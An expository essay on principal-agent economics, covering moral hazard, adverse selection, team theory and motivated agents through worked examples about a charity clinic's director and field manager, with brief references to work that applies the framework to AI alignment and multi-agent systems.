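# Moral hazard and adverse selection when principal and agent share objectives

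## What do moral hazard, adverse selection and shared objectives mean?

A principal-agent problem is the loss that can arise when a principal hands a task to an agent without being able to see everything the agent does or knows. In *The Economic Theory of Agency*, one of the subject's founding papers, Ross (1973) described the relationship as arising whenever one party acts on behalf of another, as an employee does for an employer. Economists divide the losses into two kinds. Moral hazard is loss from hidden action, where the principal cannot observe what the agent does. Adverse selection is loss from hidden information, where the agent knows something relevant that the principal does not. In the textbook account, both cause losses because the two parties want different things. How much of the loss would disappear if they shared an objective depends a good deal on what sharing an objective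 means.

Suppose a charity runs a clinic in a remote district. Its director, who works in the capital, is the principal, and the field manager she hires is the agent. She delegates to him because he is on the spot, speaks the language, and knows which villages the rains cut off. The economist Kenneth Arrow, quoted in Laffont and Martimort's *The Theory of Incentives I* (2001), pointed out that because a principal picks an agent for his specialised knowledge, she can never hope to check his performance completely.

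### Hidden action and hidden information

Suppose first that the manager cares only about his pay and his comfort. Each year the clinic either succeeds or fails, by a measure both sides accept. The chance of success is one third if he stays at the station and two thirds if he regularly visits the outlying villages. The visits cost him 10 (amounts are in thousands of dollars), including fatigue and nights away from home, valued at what he would pay to avoid them. Success is worth V = 100 to the charity. The visits therefore add about 33 in expected value at a cost of 10, so he and the charity are jointly better off if he makes them.

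He will not make the visits on a flat salary, because he bears the whole cost and receives none of the benefit, and the director cannot see where he spends his days. She can offer a bonus, b, for a successful year. The visits raise his chance of earning it from one third to two thirds, so he makes them once a third of b covers his cost of 10, at b = 30. But she then pays 30 in two years out of three, or 20 a year on average, for effort that costs him 10.

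In principle she could get the difference back by "selling the firm" to the agent, the textbook remedy that Carroll (2021) sets out in *Contract Theory*. The agent pays a fixed price and keeps whatever he produces. This fails when he has too little money to pay, and it works badly when he dislikes risk. Besley and Ghatak (2014), in *Solving Agency Problems*, raise another obstacle that applies to public services generally, including clinics. Much of what a clinic produces benefits society, and no contract can turn that benefit into the manager's income. The paper's examples of agency problems in developing countries include teachers and health workers who do not turn up for work. An employer can at least check attendance, but once the nurse is at work, she still makes many decisions that nobody can easily monitor.

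Hidden information can cause problems before anyone starts work. Suppose half the applicants for the manager's post are able, worth 60 to the charity, and can earn 50 elsewhere. The other half are worth 20 and can earn 10. A director who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average value, 40. The able applicants stay away at that salary, and once she realizes that only weak applicants remain, she will offer no more than 20. She and an able manager would both gladly have agreed to a salary of 55, but he has no easy way to prove his ability, and every weak applicant has a reason to claim the same ability.

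The manager also learns things after he takes the job. Ghatak (2026), in *Incentives and Organizational Design with Motivated Agents*, describes a manager who must decide which patients deserve treatment on special terms. The director may be able to verify whether he waived a fee, but she cannot tell whether he should have, because only he saw the patient's circumstances. If he preferred money to the mission, he could charge a destitute family and report that they were well off.

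Economists do not agree on what to call this last case. Rasmusen (2005), in *Moral Hazard*, sorts problems mainly by timing. If the manager knows his own ability before he signs and the director does not, that is adverse selection. If he discovers it only on the job, that is "moral hazard with hidden knowledge". Rasmusen concedes that not everyone recognises these categories, and he cites a simpler division by Roger Myerson, who would call taking the wrong action "moral hazard" and misreporting information "adverse selection". Myerson's division is more convenient here because much of a field manager's value lies in what he learns in the field. Laffont and Martimort add a third difficulty, non-verifiability. The director and manager may both know that the visits never took place but be unable to prove it in court.

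### Four ways to share an objective

Now suppose the manager values a successful year at the clinic at m = 24, apart from his pay. He could sincerely say that he and the director both want the clinic to succeed, but this is a much weaker statement than it sounds, because they subtract different things from the value of success. He can visit the villages on foot, at a burden to himself of 10; visit them with a driver, which costs the charity 6 and reduces his burden to 2; or stay at the station. The director values success at 100 and subtracts what the charity spends, while the manager values it at 24 and subtracts his own burden. In the right-hand column, success is worth 100, minus both the charity's spending and the manager's burden.

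| Course of action | Chance of success | Director's payoff | Manager's payoff | Payoff counting every cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit on foot | 2/3 | 67 | 6 | 57 |
| Visit with a driver | 2/3 | 61 | 14 | 59 |
| Stay at the station | 1/3 | 33 | 8 | 33 |

Both prefer success to failure under any of the three plans, but the director wants him to walk. He would rather take the driver, and if there is no driver, he would rather stay where he is. If this is a fault, they share it, because she ignores his exhaustion and he ignores her budget. Neither ranks the plans in the order the full count gives.

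**A common payoff** means that principal and agent have the same utility function, so they rank all courses of action, including gambles, the same way. If both used the right-hand column, both would choose the driver. This assumption underlies the theory of teams, which is older than incentive theory and in which the remaining difficulty is coordination. Radner (2018) defines a team as decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may act on different information.

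**A shared goal with private costs** describes the manager in the table. Economists call him a motivated agent. Ghatak models such a person as valuing the project's success in addition to his wage, while bearing the cost of his own effort. With m = 24 and no driver, the visits bring him an expected gain of 8 at a cost of 10, so he stays at home despite his convictions. At m = 30 he would go.

People can also agree on the payoff but disagree about the world, which is **a shared goal with different beliefs**. Suppose the manager adopts all the director's aims, including every cost, but believes that villagers will come to the station if it stays open late and that touring the villages achieves little. He thinks the chances in the table should be reversed. He will then stay at the station to serve the director's aims, and she will think he is shirking. If one of them has evidence that the other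 lacks, a conversation may end the dispute. If they disagree even though neither has such evidence, economists say they have differing priors, and talking need not help.

**Concern for each other's welfare** has a different object altogether. The manager may be indifferent to the clinic and fond of the director, or she may worry about his health. Besley and Ghatak use the term "other-regarding preferences" for any weight that a person puts on the income or well-being of others, whether it comes from altruism, from fairness or from concern about relative standing. Write x_P for what the director gets on her own account, x_A for what the manager gets on his, and a for the weight that each gives to the other:

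u_P = x_P + a·x_A

u_A = x_A + a·x_P

If the manager has no feeling for the clinic, x_A is just minus his own trouble. At a = 1/2, the director still narrowly prefers that he walk (62 against 60), while the manager still prefers the driver (28 against 23). At a = 1, their two functions are identical and equal the right-hand column of the table. So mutual concern leads to a common payoff, but only when each counts the other's gains and losses as fully as his or her own. With less concern than that, they may agree on many decisions but still disagree on some.

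### Wanting the outcome and wanting the credit

Two people can also appear to want the same thing because they describe rival aims in the same words. For example, the director and the manager each want to be the person who ended measles in the district. Moral philosophers draw a similar distinction, which the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological ethics* illustrates with the duty to care for one's own family. That duty gives each of us a different aim, even though we could all state it in the same sentence, whereas a duty to make things go as well as possible gives everyone one common aim.

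In research on motivation at work, the University of Southampton's *An Investigation into the Sources and Implications of Pro-social Behaviour* makes a similar distinction between action-oriented altruism, in which a worker gets satisfaction from contributing, and output-oriented altruism, in which he cares about the actual effect on other people. While the manager is the only person available to vaccinate the children, he goes out to the villages with either motive, and an observer could not tell which he has. The difference shows when a better-equipped organisation offers to take over the programme. An output-oriented manager hands over his records, but an action-oriented one finds reasons to delay because he wants to be the one who vaccinates the children.

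Ghatak's basic model uses a single term for warm glow, commitment to the mission and enjoyment of the task. That is harmless as long as the only decision is how hard to work. The difference in motive matters more in his work with Timothy Besley on who should own a public project. There, a party who walks away still cares what happens to the project, whereas someone who only wanted the credit would not. Besley and Ghatak also point out that concern for reputation can reduce effort, because a person may work less hard in order to look naturally talented.

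### Does the trouble need a conflict at all?

Most economists would say that moral hazard and adverse selection require the principal and agent to have conflicting objectives. Laffont and Martimort name conflicting objectives and decentralised information as the two basic ingredients of incentive theory. Carroll says that a model of hidden action is interesting only if the agent, left to himself, would not choose what the principal wants.

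The philosopher Travis LaCroix disagrees. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, borrows the principal-agent framework to analyse how AI systems come to act against people's wishes, and maintains that in the economic setting conflicting incentives are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a principal-agent problem. That they are not sufficient is common ground with Laffont and Martimort. A director who saw everything could write a contract that rewarded the manager for doing precisely what she would have done herself, however little he cared. (She would also need a court able to see what she saw.)

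LaCroix makes the contentious argument that a principal and agent with identical incentives can still fail, because the agent may do the wrong thing without meaning to. An earlier paper, LaCroix (2022), *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, gives a toy example. The principal picks a number between one and ten, the agent has to guess it, and both receive the prize if he is right. Their interests are identical, but if she cannot tell him the number, they lose nine times out of ten. Mitnick (2006), in *Origin of the Theory of Agency*, recalls a conversation from about 1973 in which Stephen Ross described a similar "ice cream cone problem", where an agent has to choose what the principal would like without knowing her tastes. Ross thought the problem essentially insoluble without more information about those tastes. Mitnick believed that social norms and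 institutions supply much of that information.

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) take the other side in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*. They study systems in which one AI program divides work among several others, each of which has information the supervising program lacks. They argue that this asymmetry does no harm by itself, when incentives are fully aligned and reports are truthful, but does harm when goals also diverge.

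The disagreement is partly about words. A wrong guess at the number fits Rauba and colleagues' definition of "agency loss", a gap between the outcome the principal intended and what happens. It is not an incentive problem, though, because no bonus would improve the guess. The two positions also rest on different assumptions about communication. LaCroix's guesser has no way of learning the number, while the programs that Rauba and colleagues have in mind report to their supervisor. With such reports, one honest message would win the guessing game every time. But Rauba and colleagues stress that a supervisor cannot easily take in everything its subordinates have seen. Even honest people leave things out, because they are short of time or do not realise what the other person needs to know.

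Rauba and colleagues' claim covers only parties who are "fully aligned". The manager who values success at 24 is sincere but not fully aligned with his director, so if he shirks, that is not evidence against their claim. A fair test of both claims needs a principal and agent with a common payoff, so that neither has anything to gain by idling or lying.

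## If principal and agent have exactly the same payoff, what can still go wrong?

The theory of teams, which the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner set out in a 1972 book, assumes that all members share the same interests and studies the problems that remain. According to *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation* (Arrow, 1982), Marschak wanted to treat communication as scarce. Economists had mostly written as if all relevant information would eventually reach a central authority, in which case it hardly matters who makes the decisions. It matters in a team because some of what each member knows never reaches the others.

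Maskin (2001) gives the model in symbols in *Roy Radner and incentive theory*. The state of the world, θ, is unknown, and each value it might take has a probability. Each team member i sees a private signal s_i, which narrows down θ, and then chooses an action a_i. All members have the same utility function, u(a_1, ..., a_n, θ). A rule for member i gives an action for each signal he might see. The team chooses all the rules in advance to maximize the expected value of u. Arrow adds a condition he calls informational feasibility, which requires that no member's action depend on anything he does not know.

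### Why neither idling nor lying pays

Suppose the director of a clinic follows rule r_P, her manager follows rule r_A, and both have the same expected payoff, U(r_P, r_A). If there are finitely many possible rules, some pair of them gives the highest value of U. Neither person can gain by switching from that pair while the other's rule stays fixed, because any gain would raise U above its maximum. The best joint strategy is therefore an equilibrium. McLennan (1998), in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*, used this property of common-interest games to study voting.

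The proof covers anything the manager does out of sight and anything he writes in a report, because a rule can include both. He also cannot gain by breaking the rule after he has seen his signal. If some other action were better at that point, including it in the rule would have raised U from the start.

A manager who counts all the costs the director counts therefore visits the villages without a bonus. A bonus would make no difference to him, because money she pays him leaves their common payoff unchanged. In *Incentive-based Decentralization*, Pratt and Zeckhauser (1987) describe team members as having an automatic incentive to co-operate. For groups whose interests differ, they design payments meant to align each member's objective with the group's.

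Austen-Smith and Banks, in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, showed that sincere voting, in which each person votes for what his own evidence suggests, can be irrational even among people who all want the same result. Suppose three inspectors each test a well, which is as likely to be clean as contaminated. Each test is right two times in three, the two possible mistakes are equally bad, and the well closes only if all three vote to close it. If the other two follow their tests, the vote of an inspector whose test came out clean matters only when both of them found contamination. The evidence is then two tests to one, so the well is probably contaminated and he should vote to close it. He is correcting for a clumsy voting rule without deceiving anyone, and if the three could compare results first, each would have every reason to report his own truthfully.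 The damage is limited because, by McLennan's argument, wherever sincere voting would serve the group well, some equilibrium serves it at least as well.

### What a missing fact costs

Goodwill cannot supply a fact that the manager does not have. Suppose he must order a quantity a of some drug, the right quantity is x + y, and the loss is the square of the error. He sees x, the need in his district. The director sees y, an adjustment for what other clinics can lend him, which is independent of x and has mean 0 and variance 1. Given x, his expected loss is

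E[(a − x − y)²] = (a − x)² + 1.

He does best to order a = x, but he still loses 1 on average. If she tells him y, the loss disappears, so a message is worth sending only if it costs less than 1.

A rough message may be better than an exact one when producing the message reduces the shared payoff. Suppose that y is normally distributed and that she can send a hurried estimate of it, with an error of variance 1. If he makes the best use of the estimate, his expected loss falls from 1 to 1/2. If establishing the exact figure takes 0.8 from their shared payoff and making the estimate takes 0.1, their total loss is 1 with no message, 0.8 with the exact figure and 0.6 with the estimate, so they should choose the estimate despite its errors.

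Arrow's own example concerns managers who each control one resource and do not know how much the others have. Suppose two storekeepers in different towns supply a vaccination campaign, one with vaccine and the other with syringes. Each child vaccinated is worth 1 and uses one unit from each store, while a unit kept back is worth 1/4 to the local hospital. Each store holds anything from 0 to 1,000 units, with every amount equally likely, and only its own keeper knows how many. By Arrow's method, the best rule is for each to send everything he has up to 500 units and keep the rest. The expected value is then about 354. It would be 250 if they sent nothing and about 417 if each knew the other's stock, so full information is worth about 63 per campaign and is not worth getting if it costs more.

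Under this rule the syringe keeper will sometimes send 500 syringes for 100 doses of vaccine. An auditor who found 400 unused syringes at the campaign while a hospital was short of them might well conclude that somebody had been careless. Groves and Radner (1972) worked out best rules for a larger organisation of this type, in which enterprise managers and a resource manager exchange messages about prices and demands.

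### Settling for the lesser result

The proof shows that the best pair of rules is an equilibrium, but it doesn't rule out bad equilibria. Suppose the clinic and head office must each choose a system for patient records without knowing the other's choice. If both use the same system, the new one, High, is worth 10 and the old one, Low, is worth 6. Records in different systems are useless.

| Common payoff | Manager chooses High | Manager chooses Low |
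|---|---|---|
| Director chooses High | 10 | 0 |
| Director chooses Low | 0 | 6 |

If both choose Low, neither can raise the payoff alone, because switching to High alone cuts it from 6 to 0. Control theorists call such a pair person-by-person optimal, meaning that no member can raise the payoff by changing only his own rule. A pair is team optimal if no joint change would raise the payoff either. High with High is optimal in both senses, while Low with Low is only person-by-person optimal.

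The storekeepers can get stuck in the same way. A keeper who expects no vaccine to arrive is right to send no syringes. With the numbers above, any shared ceiling between 0 and 750 is person-by-person optimal, although only 500 is best for the team. Reports can also become worthless without any ill will. If the manager expects the director not to read his reports, he may as well fill them in at random, and if she expects random entries, she has no reason to read them.

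Some teams can't get stuck this way. Gupta, Yüksel and colleagues trace the main result to a 1962 paper by Radner on static teams, in which no member's action affects what another member sees. If the loss in such a team is also smooth and bowl-shaped, then when no member can reduce it by changing alone, it is already as low as possible. The drug order meets these conditions, but in the storekeepers' problem output depends on whichever resource is scarcer, so the loss isn't smooth.

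Moral philosophers found the same problem in act-utilitarianism, which holds that an act is right if no other act open to the agent would have better consequences. In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, Regan (1980) imagined two act-utilitarians, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button to push. The world is worth 10 if both push, 6 if neither does, and 0 if only one does. If neither pushes, each has acted rightly given what the other did, yet the result is 4 worse than if both had pushed. Regan concluded that everyone's following act-utilitarianism is always compatible with the best result but does not guarantee it. The first part of this conclusion matches the equilibrium proof, and the second part allows for a worse equilibrium such as Low.

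J. L. Mackie defended act-utilitarianism by arguing, roughly, that Whiff and Poof would both push, because rational people of goodwill who know each other to be so will aim for the highest payoff. Regan agreed that they should push but denied that act-utilitarianism explains why, since the theory requires Whiff not to push if Poof for any reason does not. Regan was discussing what is objectively right, whatever the agents believe. A manager choosing a records system, however, needs to know how likely the director is to choose High, and High is the better bet if that chance is above 3/8. Mackie's advice is therefore good for anyone with modest confidence in his partner, but the payoffs alone do not justify even that much confidence.

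Regan also considered the symmetry argument that the two are in the same position, so they should do the same thing, and the best thing for both to do is push. He answered it with a different set of payoffs. Suppose the director and the manager must each decide whether to stay by the telephone this weekend. The payoff is 4 if exactly one of them stays, 3 if both stay and 0 if neither does. If they reason identically, they will both stay and get 3. Even if each tossed a suitably weighted coin, they could average no more than 3.2. To get 4, they have to do different things, which requires a rota.

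Under Regan's own theory, co-operative utilitarianism, each person should first find out who else is willing to co-operate, and then play his part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone else will behave. Woodard (2003), in *Group-Based Reasons for Action*, explains why the first step makes a difference. A person who asks only "what should I do?" compares results within a row or a column of the table, and so never compares 10 with 6. Asking "what should we do?" means comparing along the diagonal, which shows that 10 is better. Woodard disagrees with Regan about unwilling partners. He thinks the best group plan gives me some reason to do my part even if nobody else will do theirs, though I may have stronger reasons not to. If the director is certain to keep the old system, that reason would have to outweigh a sure loss of 6, and it is hard to see how it could. Woodard also concedes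 that a group which reasons well internally may face the same problem with outsiders.

Hayward (2023) argues in *Doing Our Best* that moral guidance is incomplete if it treats other people's choices as fixed facts. My options depend on what other people will do, but they are also trying to work out what they ought to do, so the guidance should cover their choices too.

In most organisations the director and the manager would simply talk to each other. If the director installs her system first and the manager can see which one it is, he will match it, so she installs High and the problem is solved. Delegation often works like this. An announcement is weaker than a visible choice, since it helps only if he takes it as a sign of what she will do, and there is always an equilibrium in which he ignores it. *Classical Utilitarianism and the Free Rider* extends this worry to precedent, arguing that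 people who publicly follow the principle of utility and nothing else could never establish one. That seems too pessimistic for High and Low. A single success with High, even an accidental one, would give both of them some reason to expect another, and they need a confidence of only 3/8.

### When the best plan is hard to find

The best plan can be hard to recognise even in a team problem that looks simple, such as the one the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen published in 1968, now known as Witsenhausen's counterexample. Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, state it as follows, with the manager and the director standing in here for the two controllers. A number X₀ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The manager sees it exactly and may shift it by any amount U, at a penalty of k²U². The director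 sees the shifted number through normal noise of variance 1 and has to estimate it. Both want the sum of the manager's penalty and the director's squared error to be low.

In Witsenhausen's problem, the manager and director can do much better than by using proportional rules, under which he shrinks every number by the same fraction and she scales her reading by another. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* recounts Radner's result that linear rules of this sort are optimal in static teams with normal distributions and quadratic losses. That result does not cover Witsenhausen's problem, because the manager's action changes what the director sees, and she does not know what he saw. In the standard case, where σ = 5 and k = 0.2, the best pair of proportional rules gives an average loss of 0.96. Suppose the manager instead moves every positive number to 5 and every negative number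 to −5. These shifts add a loss of about 0.40 on average, but the director can almost always tell 5 from −5 through the noise, so her error is close to zero and the total loss is less than half that of the proportional rules.

The manager's action has become a message. A clerk does something similar when he rounds every order to the nearest hundred, so that a colleague with a bad fax machine can still read it. For some values of k and σ, rounding beats the best proportional rules by as large a factor as one likes. Grover and Sahai (2010), in *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?*, considered the objection that the difficulty arises only because the problem gives the two parties no separate channel for talking. They argued that its core remains when such a channel exists. (A free and perfect channel would end it, of course, since the manager could just state the number.)

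Finding the best rules took far longer. Dynamic programming, the usual method for decisions in sequence, works backwards from the last decision. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) points out that this fails here because the later decision-maker does not have the earlier one's information. In 2020 the known exact results were still only person-by-person optimal, and Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous computed them numerically in *Numerical Evaluation of Exact Person-by-Person Optimal Nonlinear Control Strategies* (2020). Lu and Li have now proved exactly when proportional rules are best. For σ up to 1/2 they always are. For larger σ they are best only if k is at or above a threshold, which rises towards 2 as σ grows. In the standard case, with σ = 5 and k = 0.2, the threshold is about 1.98, so proportional rules are not best.

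Lu and Li proved that below the threshold, no optimal rule for the manager is "tame", a technical condition that covers, for example, any formula made of finitely many polynomial pieces. The ratio between the number he sees and the number he should turn it into never settles to a fixed value, however large the number he sees. This result concerns the exact optimum and does not show that a team loses much by using a simpler rule. Grover, Park and Sahai had already found strategies that stay within a constant factor of the lowest possible cost for all values of k and σ.

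Finding the best plan can be hard even when everyone shares the same reward. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) examines this difficulty for planning over a limited number of steps. A single decision-maker who sees the whole situation can find the best plan in polynomial time, meaning time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. If he sees only part of the situation, exact methods take exponential time in the worst case. With two or more decision-makers who share one reward but see different things, such as two robots pushing a box together, the problem is complete for the class NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time). No method can then solve every case in polynomial time, and any method will most likely need doubly exponential time in the worst case.

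The best pair of rules is hard to find partly because there are so many pairs. Suppose two people each choose between two actions in each of five rounds, and each privately sees one of two signals after every round. A complete rule must specify an action for each of 31 possible signal histories, so each person has about two billion possible rules, and there are more than four billion billion pairs. Searching for one person's rule at a time is unreliable because it can leave them at Low.

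*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the jump in difficulty to the lack of a common belief about the situation, and notes that a channel that made every observation public would reduce the problem to a single planner's. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) identified special cases that are much easier, some solvable in polynomial time. But they found that adding communication did not improve the worst case for any class they studied, presumably because the team must then also work out which messages are worth sending. These results all describe worst cases, and a clinic's planning may be much easier. Still, two intelligent people with the same payoff may follow a poor plan for years because neither has found a better one.

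### Moral hazard, or only missing information?

LaCroix would call several of these failures principal-agent problems. But his own guessing game, in which the agent has to name the principal's secret number, fits none of the three categories of private information in his paper. What he calls hidden knowledge belongs to the agent, and here the secret belongs to the principal. There is no hidden action, since she can watch the agent guess. And a court could easily verify the result. (Later work on assistants who do not know the goal starts from this reversed position.)

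Witsenhausen's problem would be a better example for LaCroix. If the director could see exactly what the manager had done, the manager would leave the number alone, the director would read it off, and there would be no loss. The loss therefore arises because the principal cannot observe the agent's action, which is how textbooks often define moral hazard. But the manager gains nothing from the noise, and he works to make his action easier to read. Most economists also require a conflict of objectives, so they would find neither moral hazard nor adverse selection in a team that follows its best plan.

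LaCroix also maintains that principal-agent problems are fundamentally problems of asymmetric information, not asymmetric values. High and Low is hard to reconcile with that view if the view is meant to cover every failure between aligned parties. The director and the manager both know the entire table and neither has private information, but they lack a reason to expect the same choice from each other.

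The name matters in practice because the remedies differ. If the manager ordered the wrong quantity because he never learned y, a bonus won't help him any more than it would help LaCroix's guesser, and a camera in his office will help only if it shows the director something she needs for her own decisions. She would do better to spend the money on a telephone line. But from the capital, she can hardly tell whether he made a bad order because he lacked the figure or because he did not care.

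## Does a shared goal make the agent work hard enough?

A manager who counted every cost and benefit that the director counts would need no bonus. More often, an employee wants the clinic to succeed but weighs only his own satisfaction against his own tiredness. In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), Besley and Ghatak introduced the standard model of such an employee to study how an organisation with a mission should pay people who believe in it.

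In their model, the agent chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that the project succeeds. Effort costs him e²/2, so each increase costs more than the last. The principal cannot observe his effort, but both see whether the project succeeds. Success is worth V to her and m to him, and failure is worth nothing to either. Both are risk-neutral. He has no wealth, so she can neither fine him for failure nor charge him for the job. She has to pay him a subsistence wage whatever happens, but it doesn't affect his effort and is set to zero here. For now, his prospects elsewhere are poor enough that he will take the job on any of the terms below.

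### Half the effort

If she offers a bonus b for success, his expected payoff is e(b + m) − e²/2. One more unit of effort brings him b + m and costs him e, so he stops at

e = b + m.

A rise in m therefore has the same effect on his effort as an equal rise in the bonus.

The best effort for the pair is higher. A success is worth V + m to them together, and the bonus only moves money between them, so their joint surplus is e(V + m) − e²/2. This is greatest at e = V + m, which Besley and Ghatak assume is less than 1. He would choose this effort if b were equal to V, but then she would be giving him everything that success is worth to her.

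Her own payoff is (V − b)(b + m). A slightly larger bonus makes success more likely, and each success leaves her V − b. But she also pays the increase on successes she would have had anyway, which come with probability b + m. She does best where the two effects balance, at V − b = b + m. Since she cannot fine him, the bonus can't go below zero, and so

b = max(0, (V − m)/2).

The table gives the results when success is worth 0.4 to the director. If the unit is $100,000, that is $40,000.

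| Manager's own value of success, m | Bonus | Effort | First-best effort | Joint surplus | First-best surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.135 | 0.18 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.405 |

A manager who values success as much as the director works twice as hard as one who cares only about money, and does so without a bonus. But he still does only half of what would be best for the two of them. If the manager values success at m and the director at V, his effort is (V + m)/2 for every m up to V. This is half the first-best effort and gives the pair three quarters of the possible surplus. The lost surplus grows as the manager becomes more devoted, from 0.02 at m = 0 to 0.08 at m = 0.4.

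The proportion stays fixed because the director pays him a smaller bonus the more devoted he is. When m rises by 0.1, the first-best effort also rises by 0.1, but she cuts the bonus by 0.05, so his actual effort rises by only 0.05. Once m reaches V, the bonus is zero, so any further increase in m raises his effort by the same amount and the proportion starts to improve.

Without a bonus, the agent works less than would be best for him and the principal together, because he ignores her benefit. When V = m = 0.4, success is worth 0.4 to him and 0.8 to the two of them combined, so he stops when another unit of effort would cost him 0.4. If he also counted her 0.4, he would choose an effort of 0.8 without a bonus.

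One could object that adding the two figures counts the same benefit twice. Suppose the principal and the manager both care about the clinic only because of its patients, and each thinks the patients' benefit is worth 0.4. If success is worth 0.4, the best effort is also 0.4, which is what the devoted manager chooses. On this view, sharing the goal solves the whole problem, and a manager with m = 0.5 works too hard. Besley and Ghatak's sum is reasonable if m stands for something the manager enjoys, such as pride in the work, but less so if it stands for his opinion of what the patients deserve. His effort is the same either way, so observing it would not settle which count is right. The calculations below follow Besley and Ghatak in adding both figures.

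Every clinic manager in the table would work harder for a larger bonus, yet the managers with the highest bonuses work the least, which Besley and Ghatak call a pure selection effect. An observer comparing the clinics might wrongly conclude that bonuses reduce effort. Besley and Ghatak use the model to explain Ballou and Weisbrod's finding that for-profit hospitals rely more on performance bonuses for their managers than non-profit hospitals do. The finding is consistent with the model, but it would also be expected if non-profit hospitals' work were harder to measure.

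### Better offers and a better mission

The manager works harder if his prospects elsewhere are good enough that the director has to raise his bonus to keep him. Let u be the payoff he could get in another job. With V = m = 0.4 and no bonus, he gets 0.08 from working at the clinic. Once u exceeds 0.08, the director raises the bonus until the manager's payoff at the clinic, e²/2, equals u, which makes his effort √(2u). At u = 0.18, she pays a bonus of 0.2, his effort is 0.6, and the joint surplus is 0.30 out of a possible 0.32.

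At that point his devotion no longer affects his effort. A manager with the same outside offer and m = 0.2 would also work at 0.6, but she would have to pay him a bonus of 0.4, which would leave her with nothing. The more devoted manager does the same work for a smaller bonus. As Ghatak puts it, the bonus then "taxes away" the agent's motivation. If u rose to 0.32, she would have to pay the devoted manager 0.4 as well. His effort would then reach the first best, and her payoff would fall to zero.

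The director can also raise m by changing what the clinic does. Suppose its mission can range from 0, where it only treats the sick, to 1, where it only does prevention. Her ideal is 0.2 and the manager's is 0.8. Success is worth 0.5 to her and 0.4 to him when the mission matches their own ideal, and each loses half the squared distance between the actual mission and that ideal. If she sets the mission at 0.2, V is 0.5 but m is only 0.22. She pays a bonus of 0.14, he works at 0.36, and her payoff is 0.130. If she sets it at 0.5, halfway between their ideals, V falls to 0.455 and m rises to 0.355. The bonus falls to 0.05, his effort rises to 0.405, and her payoff rises to 0.164.

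Besley and Ghatak show that, under these assumptions, a mission halfway between their preferences is always her best choice when a bonus is worth paying and she can commit to the mission in advance. If she can't commit, she will go back to 0.2 once he has taken the job. The same reasoning could explain why public bureaucracies resist innovation. While m is below V, her payoff is (V + m)²/4, so a reform that raised V by 0.05 and lowered m by 0.06 would leave her worse off. Even with the halfway mission, his effort is only half the first best, because he still ignores what success is worth to her.

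### Can pay close the gap?

The textbook remedy of selling the project to the agent would work here if he could pay for it. He would receive the full 0.4 for a success, so he would choose an effort of 0.8 and be left with a payoff of 0.32 before paying the price. Under the original contract he got 0.08 and the principal got 0.16, so both would gain at any price between 0.16 and 0.24.

But the manager has no money, and borrowing doesn't help. If a lender advances him 0.16 and can collect a repayment R only if the year succeeds, his stake in success falls from 0.8 to 0.8 − R, and so does his effort. The lender breaks even when R(0.8 − R) = 0.16, and the only solution is R = 0.4. The manager's effort is then 0.4, the same as before the sale, because he now ignores the lender's benefit as he previously ignored the director's.

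Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), gives two other cases in which a contract can achieve the first best. In one, effort alone determines the result, so the principal can pay a wage for the right result and nothing otherwise. In the other, some results are so bad that they can happen only if the agent slacks, and the principal can punish those severely. Neither case fits a clinic where a year can fail however hard the manager works.

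Groves (1973), *Incentives in Teams*, devised payments that work like a sale in an organisation with many units. Each manager cares about his own unit, and head office uses the managers' reports to allocate a resource they all need. Each manager is paid what head office expects the other units to gain, given everyone's reports, minus a fixed charge. Together with his own unit's result, this payment gives him a stake in the whole organisation's payoff, so he does best to report honestly and act in its interest if the others do.

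For example, two clinics want the same vehicle, which is worth $30,000 to one and $50,000 to the other. Only the managers know these figures. If head office gave the vehicle to whoever named the higher figure, both would exaggerate. Under Groves's rule, the first manager reports $30,000, loses the vehicle and receives a credit of $50,000 for what the other clinic gains. If he claimed $60,000, he would get a vehicle worth $30,000 and no credit. The rule would work even if each manager cared only about his own clinic.

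With one manager and one director, Groves's rule means paying the manager V for a success and charging him a fixed sum, which amounts to the sale again. A manager without savings still can't pay the fixed sum. Groves suggests treating the payments as "success indicators" instead of money, in which case their total need not match what the organisation earns. The organisation might use such points to decide who gets a vehicle, but the manager won't spend another night in the villages to earn them unless he cares about his score or expects it to bring him something he wants.

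Groves also considered ordinary profit-sharing, in which each employee gets a salary and a share of the organisation's payoff. In his model any positive share, even one per cent, is enough because it gives everyone a reason to prefer the best decision. This holds only if the best decision costs the employee nothing. With an effort cost of e²/2, a manager who cared only about money and received one per cent of V = 0.4 would choose an effort of 0.004. Groves recognised that one might expect a larger share to motivate people more strongly, but put the question outside the scope of his method.

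### Sharing everything among the staff

The clinic could have no owner and divide everything it produced among its staff. Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) is the classic analysis of this arrangement. It shows that if two or more people care only about their own pay and effort, and only their total output can be observed, no rule that always divides the whole output among them can make the efficient level of effort an equilibrium.

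*Moral hazard in teams* (Border 2004) sets out the proof in full. If output falls slightly short, anyone might have been responsible, so the rule has to cut everyone's pay enough to deter each of them. At the efficient level, the effort a person saves by producing one dollar less is worth about a dollar to him. With ten people, a one-dollar shortfall must therefore cut their total pay by about ten dollars, but there is only one dollar less to share out.

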